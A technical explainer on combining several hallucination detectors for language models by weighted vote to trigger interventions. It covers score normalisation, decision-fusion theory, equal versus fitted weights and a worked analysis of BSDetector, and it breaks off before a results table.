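# Combining several error detectors by weighted vote to trigger interventions in language-model systems

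## What a weighted trigger is and what goes into it

A weighted trigger is a rule that adds up the warnings from several imperfect checks on a language model's answer and starts an action when the total is high enough. Language models sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent output that is false or that its source does not support. No single automatic check catches them all, and Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, note that many systems produce too many answers for people to read. So the system checks every answer automatically and keeps more demanding measures for the answers that score worst.

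Each check is a detector, meaning any procedure that gives an answer an error score from 0 to 1. A higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong.

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks in what year two countries signed a treaty, and the model answers 1887. The first detector puts the same question to the model five more times. Three of the new answers are 1887 and two are 1878, so the error score is 2/5, or 0.4. The second detector computes a score of 0.3 from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. The third asks the model how sure it is, and the reply, "90 per cent", becomes an error score of 0.1. The designers have given the detectors weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the weighted sum is 0.20 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.31. This is above their threshold of 0.30, so the trigger fires, and the system looks up an encyclopedia article and has the model answer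 again from it. With equal weights, the combined score would have been 0.27, and the user would have received 1887 with no further check.

For K detectors the rule is:

s = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + … + wK·sK, and the trigger fires if s exceeds t.

Doubling every weight and the threshold doesn't change when the trigger fires, so only the ratios matter. Designers often make the weights add up to 1, which keeps s between 0 and 1. Bouchard and Chauhan use confidence instead of error, and flag an answer when its weighted confidence falls below a threshold. This is equivalent to flagging an answer when its weighted error score is high. If the weights add up to 1, a confidence threshold of 0.7 is the same as an error threshold of 0.3.

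### The detectors

| Family | What it measures | Access it needs | Extra model calls | Error it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling consistency | How far repeated answers to one question disagree | Output text | Usually 5 to 20, plus comparisons | A false answer that the model repeats every time |
| Token-probability score | How probable the model found the words it produced | Token probabilities | None | A false answer produced with high probability |
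| Self-reported confidence | The model's own statement of how sure it is | Output text | None or one | A false answer that the model rates as certain |
| Verifier | Whether a model prompted or trained as a judge accepts the answer | Output text | One per verifier | An error that the verifier would also have made |
| Check against a source document | Whether a trusted text supports the answer | A document or database | A search and a comparison | An error that the document contains too |

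Versions of sampling consistency differ in what they count as agreement. The crudest measures the share of repeats that match the answer word for word, so rewording lowers the score even when the meaning is the same. Others use a natural language inference model, a classifier that labels two texts as agreeing, contradicting or neither. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ p·log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give an example in which four of five answers confirm that a bank's profit rose and one denies it, so the entropy is about 0.50. If all five agree, it is 0.

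That zero is a weakness because a model can give the same wrong answer five times. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on seven data sets with four language models. Among the questions that drew a hallucination, the share whose sampled answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous trivia questions to 99% on a set of financial summaries. Standard semantic entropy gives all of those errors its lowest score.

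Token probabilities can help there. In one case from Pawar and colleagues, the right answer was "December 15, 2022" and the model got only the year wrong, answering 2021. Suppose such an answer consists of four tokens (the word pieces that a model produces one at a time) with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Their geometric mean is 0.62 and their minimum is 0.2, which give error scores of 0.38 and 0.8. The minimum is more sensitive to a single doubtful digit, but it also reacts to a single unusual but harmless word. Neither measure helps when the model gave the wrong digit a high probability. Pawar and colleagues found that, when all the sampled answers agreed, 21–56% of hallucinated cases, depending on the data set, had lower token uncertainty than the median correct case.

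Self-reported confidence is the easiest detector to add, since it works with any model that can answer a question, but it is also the one designers most often distrust. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) advises against using it alone because agents in a debate grew more confident even when their answers were wrong.

A verifier can be the answering model itself, called without the earlier conversation, or a different model. Bouchard and Chauhan's verifiers reply "correct", "incorrect" or "I am not sure", which are scored as errors of 0, 1 and 0.5. A model trained for the job can still flag too much. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports that a purpose-built detector caught almost every hallucination, but only 36–57% of its warnings pointed to real ones. Many of the other warnings concerned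 refusals or incomplete answers. The developers sent every warning to a model from another family, which separated the hallucinations from the omissions.

A check against a source document is the only one of the five that uses outside evidence. If the model gives a central bank's rate as 4.25% and the bank's latest record lists 5.00%, it no longer matters whether the model gives the same answer each time it is asked. The check is only as reliable as the document, and for many open questions no trusted document exists.

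Another family of detectors reads the model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally as it writes. These detectors need the model's weights, which customers of a commercial interface do not have. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors, eight of them from this family, on 17 data sets. Some of the eight scored highest in the comparison, but the family's average was barely higher than that of the token-probability detectors on some models and lower on others.

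### Putting scores into one sum

A detector can pass on its graded score, or it can apply a cut-off and pass on a yes/no flag, 1 or 0. With flags, the sum becomes a weighted count of votes. In the treaty example, a cut-off of 0.5 makes all three detectors vote no, so the total is 0 and the trigger does not fire, whereas the graded scores reached 0.31 because two mild warnings added up. Flags lose information, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. Three equally weighted votes also allow only four totals, which leaves the designer few places to put the threshold. However, flags don't require the detectors to share a scale, and they prevent one extreme score from dominating the total. Pawar and colleagues report such extremes in one component of their token score.

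Graded scores must have the same direction and scale before they are added. In the treaty example, if the designer forgets to invert the model's 90% confidence, it contributes 0.18 to the sum instead of 0.02, and the trigger becomes more likely to fire as the model becomes more confident. Scales differ too. The entropy of ten answers can reach 2.3, while an average log-probability runs from 0 downwards without limit. If either is added unscaled to a score between 0 and 1, it can outweigh that score even if its weight is smaller.

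*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedies. Min-max scaling maps the observed range onto 0 to 1 and needs no labels. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to examples labelled right or wrong, and isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function to them. If a score has a known maximum, a designer can divide by it, as Bouchard and Chauhan do with semantic entropy. For five answers the maximum is log 5, about 1.61, so the score in the bank-profit example becomes 0.31.

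Even when all detectors score on a common range, a detector's influence on the weighted sum is its weight times the spread of its scores. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, most consistency scores lay between 0.1 and 0.3. With a weight of 0.5, such a detector moves the sum by 0.1 between its usual low and its usual high. A detector that swings from 0 to 1 moves the sum by 0.2 with a weight of only 0.2. Published weights can therefore mislead a reader who does not know the spreads.

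### Three ways to get the weights

Hand-set weights are chosen by judgement or taken from another task, rather than fitted to labelled examples from the current task. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes a tool that looks for planted items in a search index. The tool has five default weights, ranging from 1.0 to 0.2, which users can change.

To tune the weights, the designer searches for the best values on labelled examples and then freezes them. Bouchard and Chauhan use graded answers to find the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that best rank wrong answers above right ones, and then choose a threshold. In a variant, they search for the weights and threshold together.

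A learned combiner is a classifier trained on detector scores to predict error. The simplest is logistic regression, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w1·s1 + … + wK·sK))

and reads p as the probability that the answer is wrong. Suppose the trigger fires when p exceeds 0.5. That happens exactly when w1·s1 + … + wK·sK exceeds −b. For any other cut-off c, the sum has to exceed log(c/(1−c)) − b. At run time, then, logistic regression is also a weighted sum with fixed weights and a threshold. The same holds for the "Stacked" classifier of Pawar and colleagues, which standardises a long list of features, compresses them by principal component analysis and feeds the result to logistic regression. Every step before the final curve is linear, so the whole pipeline amounts to one long weighted sum.

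Weighting schemes differ in where the weights come from, whether they may be negative, and whether one detector may change the meaning of another, so "fixed or learned" is a poor description of the choice. Bouchard and Chauhan's search forbids negative weights, while ordinary logistic regression allows them. If two detectors both react to the length of an answer, and one reacts to little else, giving that one a negative weight can remove some of the influence of length from the other. A negative weight can also be an accident of a small training set.

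Interaction departs further from a plain sum, in which a detector has the same weight whatever the others show. The "Gated" method of Pawar and colleagues uses semantic entropy when the sampled answers form two or more groups, and a classifier over token features when they form one. A weighted sum of the two scores cannot reproduce that switch, but a random forest, which averages many small decision trees, can learn such switches from labelled examples. Interaction does not always require labels. CoCoA, a published score that Pawar and colleagues also tested, multiplies the token uncertainty of an answer by its average difference in meaning from the sampled alternatives, so the score stays near zero if either factor is near zero, even when the other is high.

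### Measuring a trigger

Suppose that someone has graded 1,000 answers and sorted them by combined error score (the counts are invented):

| Combined score | Average score | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or less | 0.15 | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Over 0.30, up to 0.60 | 0.45 | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Over 0.60 | 0.65 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| All | | 200 | 800 | 20% |

With the threshold at 0.30, the trigger flags 120 of the 200 wrong answers, a recall of 60%. It also flags 80 of the 800 right answers, a false-positive rate of 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.60 cuts the false-positive rate to 2.5% but also lowers the recall to 30%.

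Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 120 out of 200. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, it depends on how common errors are. If only 20 answers in 1,000 were wrong, the same rates would yield 12 correct flags and 98 false alarms. A trigger with acceptable precision on a hard benchmark can therefore produce mostly false alarms on easy traffic, where errors are rarer.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The table has 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in 121,200 of them, counting each pair in the same row as half, so the AUROC is 0.76.

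Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the bottom band, the average score is 0.65 but 75% of the answers are wrong, a gap of 0.10. The gap in each of the other bands is 0.05. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each by its band's share of the answers: 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.054. Calibration matters because it lets a designer calculate the threshold from what a false alarm wastes (C) and what catching an error saves (B). Intervening is worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds C/(B + C). With C at 1 and B at 9, the threshold is 0.1.

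Most papers compare detectors by AUROC, which summarizes ranking performance across all possible thresholds, but a trigger uses only one threshold. Another detector could have the same AUROC of 0.76 yet catch only 23% of the errors at a false-positive rate of 10%, if it caught every error by the time it flagged half of the right answers. The two detectors would be far from equally useful to a system that can tolerate 10% false alarms. Pawar and colleagues saw the order change on the ambiguous trivia questions, where their token score led at false-positive rates of 1–3% but CoCoA led at higher rates.

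AUROC also doesn't reflect shifts in the scores that preserve their ranking. Halving every score in the table leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.30 then catches only the answers that used to score above 0.60, and recall drops from 60% to 30%. This is why *The First Token Knows* (2026), which proposes a low-compute detector based on the first token of the answer, calls for thresholds calibrated for the target domain.

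### What the trigger sets off

The trigger starts an intervention, and the threshold should reflect the downside of intervening on a right answer. A retry, for example, uses extra model calls and may replace a right answer with a wrong one. It should also be compared with plain resampling and voting, which use no confidence signal. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) found that this simpler method produced most of the improvement in its paired tests.

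Correction, where the system changes the output, carries a similar risk. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies contrastive decoding, which shifts next-word probabilities to suppress hallucinated content, in models that describe images. The method degraded some correct descriptions and introduced hallucinations into others when it was applied at every step, so *HALMES* uses it only in stretches that a detector marks as risky. *Features as Rewards* (2026) measures the same risk with a "stable rate", the chance that a wrongly flagged passage comes through the intervention intact.

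Retrieving evidence requires a search and adds a delay, and an irrelevant document may lead the model away from a right answer. Withholding a right answer deprives the user of it. Withholding is attractive because it can raise accuracy among the answers that remain. On one set of open questions, Bouchard and Chauhan found that accuracy rose from 28% over all answers to 63% over those with a confidence above 0.6. The 63% doesn't account for the right answers that were withheld. The loss also falls unevenly across kinds of question, and Mittal and Mittal (2026) point out in *Does the Ranking Hold?* that two detectors can withhold the same share of answers but affect different kinds of question.

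Escalation to a person takes reviewers' time, which Pawar and colleagues treat as limited. In the example with 20 errors per 1,000 answers, reviewers would open 110 cases to find 12 mistakes.

A system can use different interventions for different flags. A contradiction with a source document calls for checking the evidence, while disagreement among repeated answers may call for another question. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* proposes matching interventions to flags in this way for groups of models. A system that keeps only the weighted sum cannot do this, because the same sum, such as 0.31, can come mostly from one detector or mostly from another. The designer has to store the separate scores as well.

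## Theory: what weight each detector should get

The weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the treaty example were guesses. If detectors raise yes/no flags and make their mistakes independently, the designer can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the best weights from each detector's recall and false-positive rate alone. But real detectors often fail on the same answers, and the designer has to estimate the rates from labelled examples. These two complications explain why weights can turn negative and why equal weights are harder to beat than the formula suggests.

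### Independent flags

Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, so the odds of error are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. By Bayes' theorem, a detector's report multiplies these odds by the probability of that report for a wrong answer divided by its probability for a right one. A verifier with a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 is six times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one. Its flag raises the odds to 1.5, which is a 60% probability of error. If it doesn't flag the answer, the odds are multiplied by 0.40/0.90 and the probability of error falls to 10%.

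With several independent detectors, the odds are multiplied once for each, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Let π be the share of answers that are wrong, TPR a detector's recall and FPR its false-positive rate, and let f be 1 if the detector raises a flag and 0 if it doesn't. Then, with natural logarithms:

log-odds of error = log[π/(1−π)] + Σ log[(1−TPRi)/(1−FPRi)] + Σ wi·fi

wi = log[TPRi(1−FPRi) / (FPRi(1−TPRi))]

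The first two terms give the log-odds when no detector fires, and each flag adds its own wi. The earlier cut-off of C/(B + C) for the probability of error is the same as odds of C/B, with C the cost of a false alarm and B the cost of a miss. (B should be smaller if the intervention often fails to repair the answer.) So the trigger fires if

Σ wi·fi > log(C/B) + log[(1−π)/π] + Σ log[(1−FPRi)/(1−TPRi)]

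With independent flags and enough labelled examples, logistic regression would arrive at these weights.

Engineers and social scientists reached the rule separately. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derives it for surveillance and communication systems that combine the decisions of several sensors. A later review, *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997), describes that result as a weighted sum of yes/no decisions, with weights that depend on each sensor's rates of false alarms and misses. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) derives the rule for people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as three department heads who manage a firm.

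Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give a voter who is right with probability p the weight log(p/(1−p)). This is the special case of a detector that is equally reliable on right and wrong answers. TPR and 1−FPR then both equal p, so the general formula gives 2·log(p/(1−p)). The factor of 2 is common to all voters and doesn't change the outcome of the vote. After proving their theorem, Shapley and Grofman learned that the mathematics had already appeared in pattern recognition and automata theory.

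In one of their examples, five people decide independently, two of them right 90% of the time and three right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the best members alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, because it follows the two best members when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

If the detectors err independently, each detector's weight depends only on its own true-positive and false-positive rates. A designer can add or remove other detectors without recalculating it, although the threshold changes. The share of wrong answers and the costs of missed errors and false alarms affect only the threshold. If a trigger moves from a hard benchmark to easier traffic and the detectors' rates stay the same, the weights should not change.

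A less accurate detector can deserve more weight than a more accurate one. For example, a check against a source document might flag 10% of wrong answers and 0.1% of right ones. If 20% of answers are wrong, it classifies 82% of answers correctly, compared with 84% for the verifier described above. But its weight is 4.71 and the verifier's is 2.60, because a flag from the document check is much stronger evidence of error. Setting weights in proportion to accuracy would wrongly give the verifier more weight.

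### Three detectors worked through

The following rates are invented, and 20% of answers are again wrong.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling consistency | 0.70 | 0.15 | 2.58 |
| Verifier | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.60 |
| Self-reported confidence | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.35 |

For consistency, the calculation is log[(0.70 × 0.85)/(0.15 × 0.30)] = log 13.2 = 2.58. If the detectors are independent, 1,000 answers divide on average as follows:

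| Flags raised | Sum of weights | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.8 | 550.8 | 3% |
| Self-report only | 1.35 | 7.2 | 61.2 | 11% |
| Consistency only | 2.58 | 39.2 | 97.2 | 29% |
| Verifier only | 2.60 | 25.2 | 61.2 | 29% |
| Consistency and self-report | 3.93 | 16.8 | 10.8 | 61% |
| Verifier and self-report | 3.95 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 61% |
| Consistency and verifier | 5.18 | 58.8 | 10.8 | 84% |
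| All three | 6.53 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 95% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, log(C/B) is 0. The share of wrong answers then adds log 4, or 1.39, to the threshold, and the detectors add 1.04, 0.81 and 0.25, for a total of 3.49. It takes at least two flags to reach this threshold, and any two are enough, so the best rule is a simple two-out-of-three majority. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 with a threshold of 1.5 would give the same decisions. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the exact conditions under which log-odds weights reduce to a simple majority.

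The majority rule catches 112 of the 200 wrong answers and flags 30 of the 800 right ones. It makes 118 mistakes, while the verifier alone would make 160 and consistency alone would make 180. Self-report alone would make 220, more than the 200 mistakes of a system that never intervenes. It is still useful as a third vote, because the best rule without it requires flags from both of the other detectors and makes 128 mistakes.

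If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls by log 3 to 2.39. Consistency or the verifier can then trigger the intervention alone. The system catches 176 of the 200 wrong answers but also flags 188 right ones. Self-report still has a weight of 1.35, but the designer could remove it without changing any decision. Its flag isn't enough alone, and it isn't needed when another detector has fired. Self-report would matter again only if a miss were more than 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm, because its flag could then trigger the intervention alone.

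A detector can also lose its influence when fewer answers are wrong. With equal costs and 5% of answers wrong, the threshold is 5.05. The weighted sum passes it only when consistency and the verifier both fire, so no other detector affects the decision. A detector's weight is therefore not enough to determine its influence, even when every detector outputs only yes or no.

The rates, and so the weights, also depend on each detector's own cut-off. Viswanathan and Varshney explain that the best cut-offs depend on one another, so a designer can't optimize each detector separately and then combine them. Sometimes even identical detectors should use different cut-offs, though using the same one often reduces performance only slightly.

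Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) proved in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* that two identical, independent detectors can't achieve a higher recall than one at the same false-positive rate, whereas three can. With two, intervening only when both flag an error gives a lower false-positive rate than one detector, and intervening when either does gives a higher one. To match the single detector's rate, the system has to toss a coin whenever the two disagree, which gives the same recall as one detector.

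They also measured how much performance is lost by combining yes-or-no flags instead of graded scores. In their example, four sensors each have a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Firing when at least two sensors flag gives a recall of 0.9995 and a false-positive rate of 0.014. Adding up the four raw measurements gives a similar recall, 0.9998, but a false-positive rate of 0.001. They found that performance came close to that of the raw measurements when each sensor added one or more bits about how sure it was.

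### Detectors that fail together

Independence here means that, among wrong answers, a flag from one detector doesn't make a flag from the other more or less likely, and that the same holds among right answers. Across all answers, two detectors will usually still agree more often than chance because both react to errors, and the formula allows for this. A confidently repeated false answer breaks independence, because sampling consistency, self-report and a verifier built on the same model can all miss it together.

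Suppose a designer adds the consistency detector twice by mistake. When it fires, the true probability of error is 54%, but the formula counts two independent flags and gives 84%, so the trigger acts on overstated evidence. When it doesn't fire, the formula overstates the evidence that the answer is right just as much. Near-duplicate detectors cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

Sometimes no set of weights can fix this. Shapley and Grofman describe three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which one. The other two are each right with probability r, independently of each other. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. The best rule therefore follows a two-to-one majority but reverses a unanimous vote, and no weighted sum can do both. The example is contrived, and the gain is small when r is high. At r = 0.9, the success rate rises from 81% to 82%.

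In Shapley and Grofman's next example, which is closer to a practical design, nine voters form three independent groups of three, with that same dependence inside each group. At r = 0.9, each voter is right 60% of the time and a simple majority of all nine is right 88.6%. Taking a majority within each group and then a majority of the groups raises this to 90.5%, which they say no single weighted vote can match. They recommend dividing correlated voters into blocs, finding the best rule inside each bloc, and giving each bloc a log-odds weight based on its overall reliability. In a language-model system, three detectors computed from the same sampled answers could form one bloc, and a document check could form another.

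*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* gives an exact rule for dependent flags. It extends Chair and Varshney's rule by adding terms for correlations among pairs, triples and larger groups of detectors, and reduces to their rule when all the correlations are zero. Three detectors have four correlations to estimate on wrong answers and four on right ones, but ten detectors have 1,013 of each, too many to determine from any ordinary set of labelled answers.

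Graded scores are easier to handle if their averages and covariances describe them well. Let d be the list of differences between each detector's average score on wrong answers and its average on right ones, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how widely the scores vary and how they vary together. If Σ is the same for wrong and right answers, the weights that best separate the two groups are

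w = Σ⁻¹d

If the scores also follow normal distributions, no other rule of any kind ranks answers better, because the squared terms in the log of the likelihood ratio cancel when the covariances are equal, leaving a weighted sum of the scores.

Take two scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, with correlation ρ within each group. The formula then gives weights proportional to d1 − ρd2 and d2 − ρd1. Each detector's weight falls as the other improves, which never happens with independent detectors. Suppose the separations d1 and d2 are 1.0 and 0.5. The stronger score alone has an AUROC of 0.760, assuming normal distributions, and the combinations compare as follows:

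| Correlation | Best weights | AUROC, best weights | AUROC, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.785 | 0.773 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.760 | 0.730 |
| 0.8 | 1 and −0.5 | 0.785 | 0.712 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker score gets no weight even though it is informative when used alone. A score correlated at 0.5 with the stronger one would be expected to show half of its separation, which is exactly what the weaker score shows, so it adds nothing to the stronger score. Weighting the two scores equally makes the combination worse than the stronger score alone at any correlation above 0.125.

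When the correlation is 0.8, we would expect the weaker score to have a separation of 0.8, but it has only 0.5. Most of what it shares with the stronger score is noise, so subtracting half the weaker score from the stronger one improves the ranking, as with the two detectors that both react to length. But if the correlation on new data were 0, the same weights of 1 and −0.5 would give an AUROC of 0.68, well below that of the stronger score alone. A designer who expects the traffic to change may reasonably give up the gain and forbid negative weights.

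Correlation also limits how much a large set of detectors can achieve. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent judges would be worth as much as J equally good judges with correlation ρ:

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

Five scores with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent scores. If each score has a separation of 1, averaging the five raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.80, whereas averaging five independent scores would raise it to 0.94. Adding more detectors of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent scores can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here.

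A weaker detector that makes different mistakes can therefore help more than a stronger one that makes similar mistakes. If the first detector has a separation of 1.0, adding a second with the same separation and a correlation of 0.8 with the first raises the combined separation to 1.05. Adding an independent detector with a separation of 0.5 instead raises it to 1.12. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* (2015) similarly reports that diversity trades off linearly against accuracy in large groups of forecasters.

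### Why crude weights can do well

These formulas assume known rates and correlations, but a designer has only estimates. Suppose the designer sets the weights in the three-detector example by grading 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. The designer then estimates the verifier's recall from the 20 wrong answers and its false-positive rate from the 80 correct ones. The estimated weights are 2.6 for the verifier and 1.35 for self-report, each with a standard error of about 0.6. The gap between them is only about one and a half times its own standard error, so 100 answers are too few to conclude with any confidence that self-report should have the smaller weight. Grading 1,000 answers would reduce the standard errors to about 0.2, which is small enough to support that conclusion.

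Some methods estimate the rates without labels, but they rely even more on the detectors being independent. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* evaluates each detector against the combined decision of the others. Shapley and Grofman mention a similar method, which measures how often each voter agrees with the majority. If most of the detectors miss the same errors, such a method will raise their weights because they agree with one another and lower the weight of the one detector that catches those errors.

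Moderate errors in the weights change the result very little. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls this a "flat maximum". For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the weights are swapped. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the two sums correlate at 0.93. With yes/no flags, different weights can give exactly the same decisions. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, weights of 0.26 for each of the two best members and 0.16 for each of the others produce the same outcomes as weights of 0.47 and 0.02.

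Dawes, a psychologist, calls a linear model "improper" if its weights come from intuition, chance or a decision to make them equal, instead of from fitting. He collected the correlations between several models' predictions and the outcomes they were meant to predict:

| Prediction | Cases and predictors | Weights inferred from human judges | Random weights with the right signs | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
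|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.50 and 0.43 (two sets of judges) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse | 3 dimensions | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Equal weights beat regression on both sets of students but did clearly worse on the patients, where there were 78 cases per predictor. Dawes says regression starts to do better at 15 to 20 cases per predictor, citing computer simulations and a mathematical analysis by Einhorn and Hogarth (1975). This threshold is a rough guide, since equal weights still did much better on the teachers' ratings, where the regression weights came from half of the 111 students, or about 18 per predictor.

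The column for human judges is most relevant to hand-set weights. Researchers inferred the weights in this column from the judges' own predictions, so they show how heavily people implicitly counted each piece of information. Equal weights did better in every case, and on the students even random weights did better on average. Dawes's evidence thus supports weighting detectors equally when labels are scarce, but not setting unequal weights by intuition, unless the designer knows something about the detectors that these judges didn't know about their predictors.

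Economists who combine forecasts have similarly found that a simple average often does as well as or better than an average with weights estimated from past errors. Daniel Kahneman goes further than Dawes in a passage that Cook quotes, saying that formulas with equal weights are often superior.

A calculation shows how the two kinds of loss balance. Take five uncorrelated detectors with separations of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The best weights are in those proportions and give an AUROC of 0.864. Equal weights give 0.852, so ignoring the differences in quality loses about 5% of the combined separation, however much data there is. Estimated weights lose a share that shrinks as the data grow, roughly

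(K − 1)(1/nW + 1/nR) / (2D²)

where K is the number of detectors, nW and nR are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the labelled set, and D is the combined separation under the best weights, here 1.55. With 20% of answers wrong, the two losses are equal at about 105 labelled answers. With 50, the estimated weights reach an AUROC of only about 0.84 and equal weights are better. With 1,000, the estimated weights lose about half a per cent of the separation and are clearly better.

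This calculation favours estimation because it assumes the correlations are known. Estimating them too would require more graded answers. The number of wrong answers matters more than the total. If only 2% of answers were wrong, the designer would need to grade about 860 answers before estimated weights caught up, because only about 17 of those would be errors.

Equal weights fail when detectors differ too much in quality. Adding three useless, independent scores to one with a separation of 1 lowers the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 if all four have equal weight. Experts already had reason to believe in the predictors Dawes used, and he argues that people are good at choosing predictors but bad at combining them. One good predictor may even be enough. In a study he cites, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were right about 74% of them on average, while the ratio of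 assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly.

The signs of the weights also have to be right. Dawes assumes that a higher value on each predictor indicates the same outcome whatever the other predictors show. The direction is clear for most error detectors, but one detector in a strongly correlated pair may need a negative weight, as in the example with a correlation of 0.8, and equal weights then do worst. The assumption also fails if one detector changes the meaning of another. The true relationship does not have to be a plain sum. The experimenters calculated the ellipses' values by multiplying the dimensions in pairs and adding the products, and equal weights on the three dimensions still had a correlation of 0.97 with those values.

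Another limit is that Dawes measured success by correlation. Critics objected that this ignores how much worse some mistakes are than others. He replied that most social choices are comparative, such as picking the best applicants for a fixed number of places, and need only a good ranking. That is also true of a trigger that sends the 50 worst answers of the day to a reviewer, but a trigger that compares each answer with a fixed threshold as it arrives needs more than a good ranking.

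The three-detector example shows how much the threshold can matter. Suppose the designer keeps the treaty example's weights, giving 0.5 to consistency, 0.3 to the verifier and 0.2 to self-report, and triggers an intervention when the weights of the detectors that flag an answer add up to more than 0.50. This rule makes 122 mistakes per 1,000 answers, only four more than the best possible rule when false alarms and missed errors count equally. With the treaty example's threshold of 0.30, a consistency flag alone triggers an intervention, and the rule makes 176 mistakes, more than using the verifier alone.

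## Published fixed-weight rules, worked through by hand

If a paper gives a rule's full formula and threshold, readers can work out every combination of detector scores that triggers an intervention. These combinations are sometimes very different from what readers would expect from the weights.

### BSDetector

Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, introduced BSDetector, an early rule for models that customers can reach only through a commercial interface. It computes confidence instead of error:

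C = 0.7·O + 0.3·S

O is the "observed consistency" between the original answer and five further answers to the same question. A natural language inference model estimates the probability that each further answer contradicts the original. Each further answer scores 0.8 times one minus that probability, plus 0.2 if it matches the original exactly, and O is the average of the five scores. Chen and Mueller added the exact match because inference models can be unreliable on single-word answers.

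S, the "self-reflection certainty", is the average of two scores. The model reads the question and the proposed answer and chooses "correct" (1), "incorrect" (0) or "I am not sure" (0.5). It is then asked whether it is really sure, and chooses again.

Multiplying out the brackets gives weights of 0.56 for contradiction, 0.14 for exact match and 0.30 for self-reflection. Suppose four of the five samples repeat the original answer word for word and the fifth fully contradicts it, so O is 0.8. If the model replies "correct" and then "I am not sure", S is 0.75. The confidence is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.785, so the error score is 0.215.

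Chen and Mueller included self-reflection to catch an error that sampling misses, a nonsensical answer that the model gives every time, but their weights limit how well it can do this. If all five samples repeat a false answer exactly, O is 1 and the confidence cannot fall below 0.70, even if the model calls the answer incorrect both times. If the model calls an answer correct both times but two of the five samples contradict it, the confidence is almost the same, at 0.72. A designer who wants to catch repeated errors must therefore set the confidence threshold above 0.70.

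The three choices replaced a scale from 0 to 100, on which the models nearly always rated themselves above 90. Ratings between 90 and 100 would have moved the confidence by 0.03 at most, whereas the three choices can move it by 0.30. The new prompt also asks for an analysis before the choice and does not tell the model that it wrote the proposed answer, so the detector is closer to a verifier than to a self-report of confidence.

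Chen and Mueller do not explain how they chose 0.7. They recommend a larger value the more one trusts the model's self-reflection, but in their formula a larger value gives self-reflection less weight. Giving it more weight requires lowering the value.

The exact-match term is almost always 0 for long answers, because two paragraphs written separately rarely match word for word. The confidence then cannot exceed 0.86, so a threshold of 0.9 that might work on multiple-choice questions would flag nearly every essay.

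The tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K and SVAMP), multiple-choice commonsense questions (CSQA) and trivia (TriviaQA). With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the AUROCs were:

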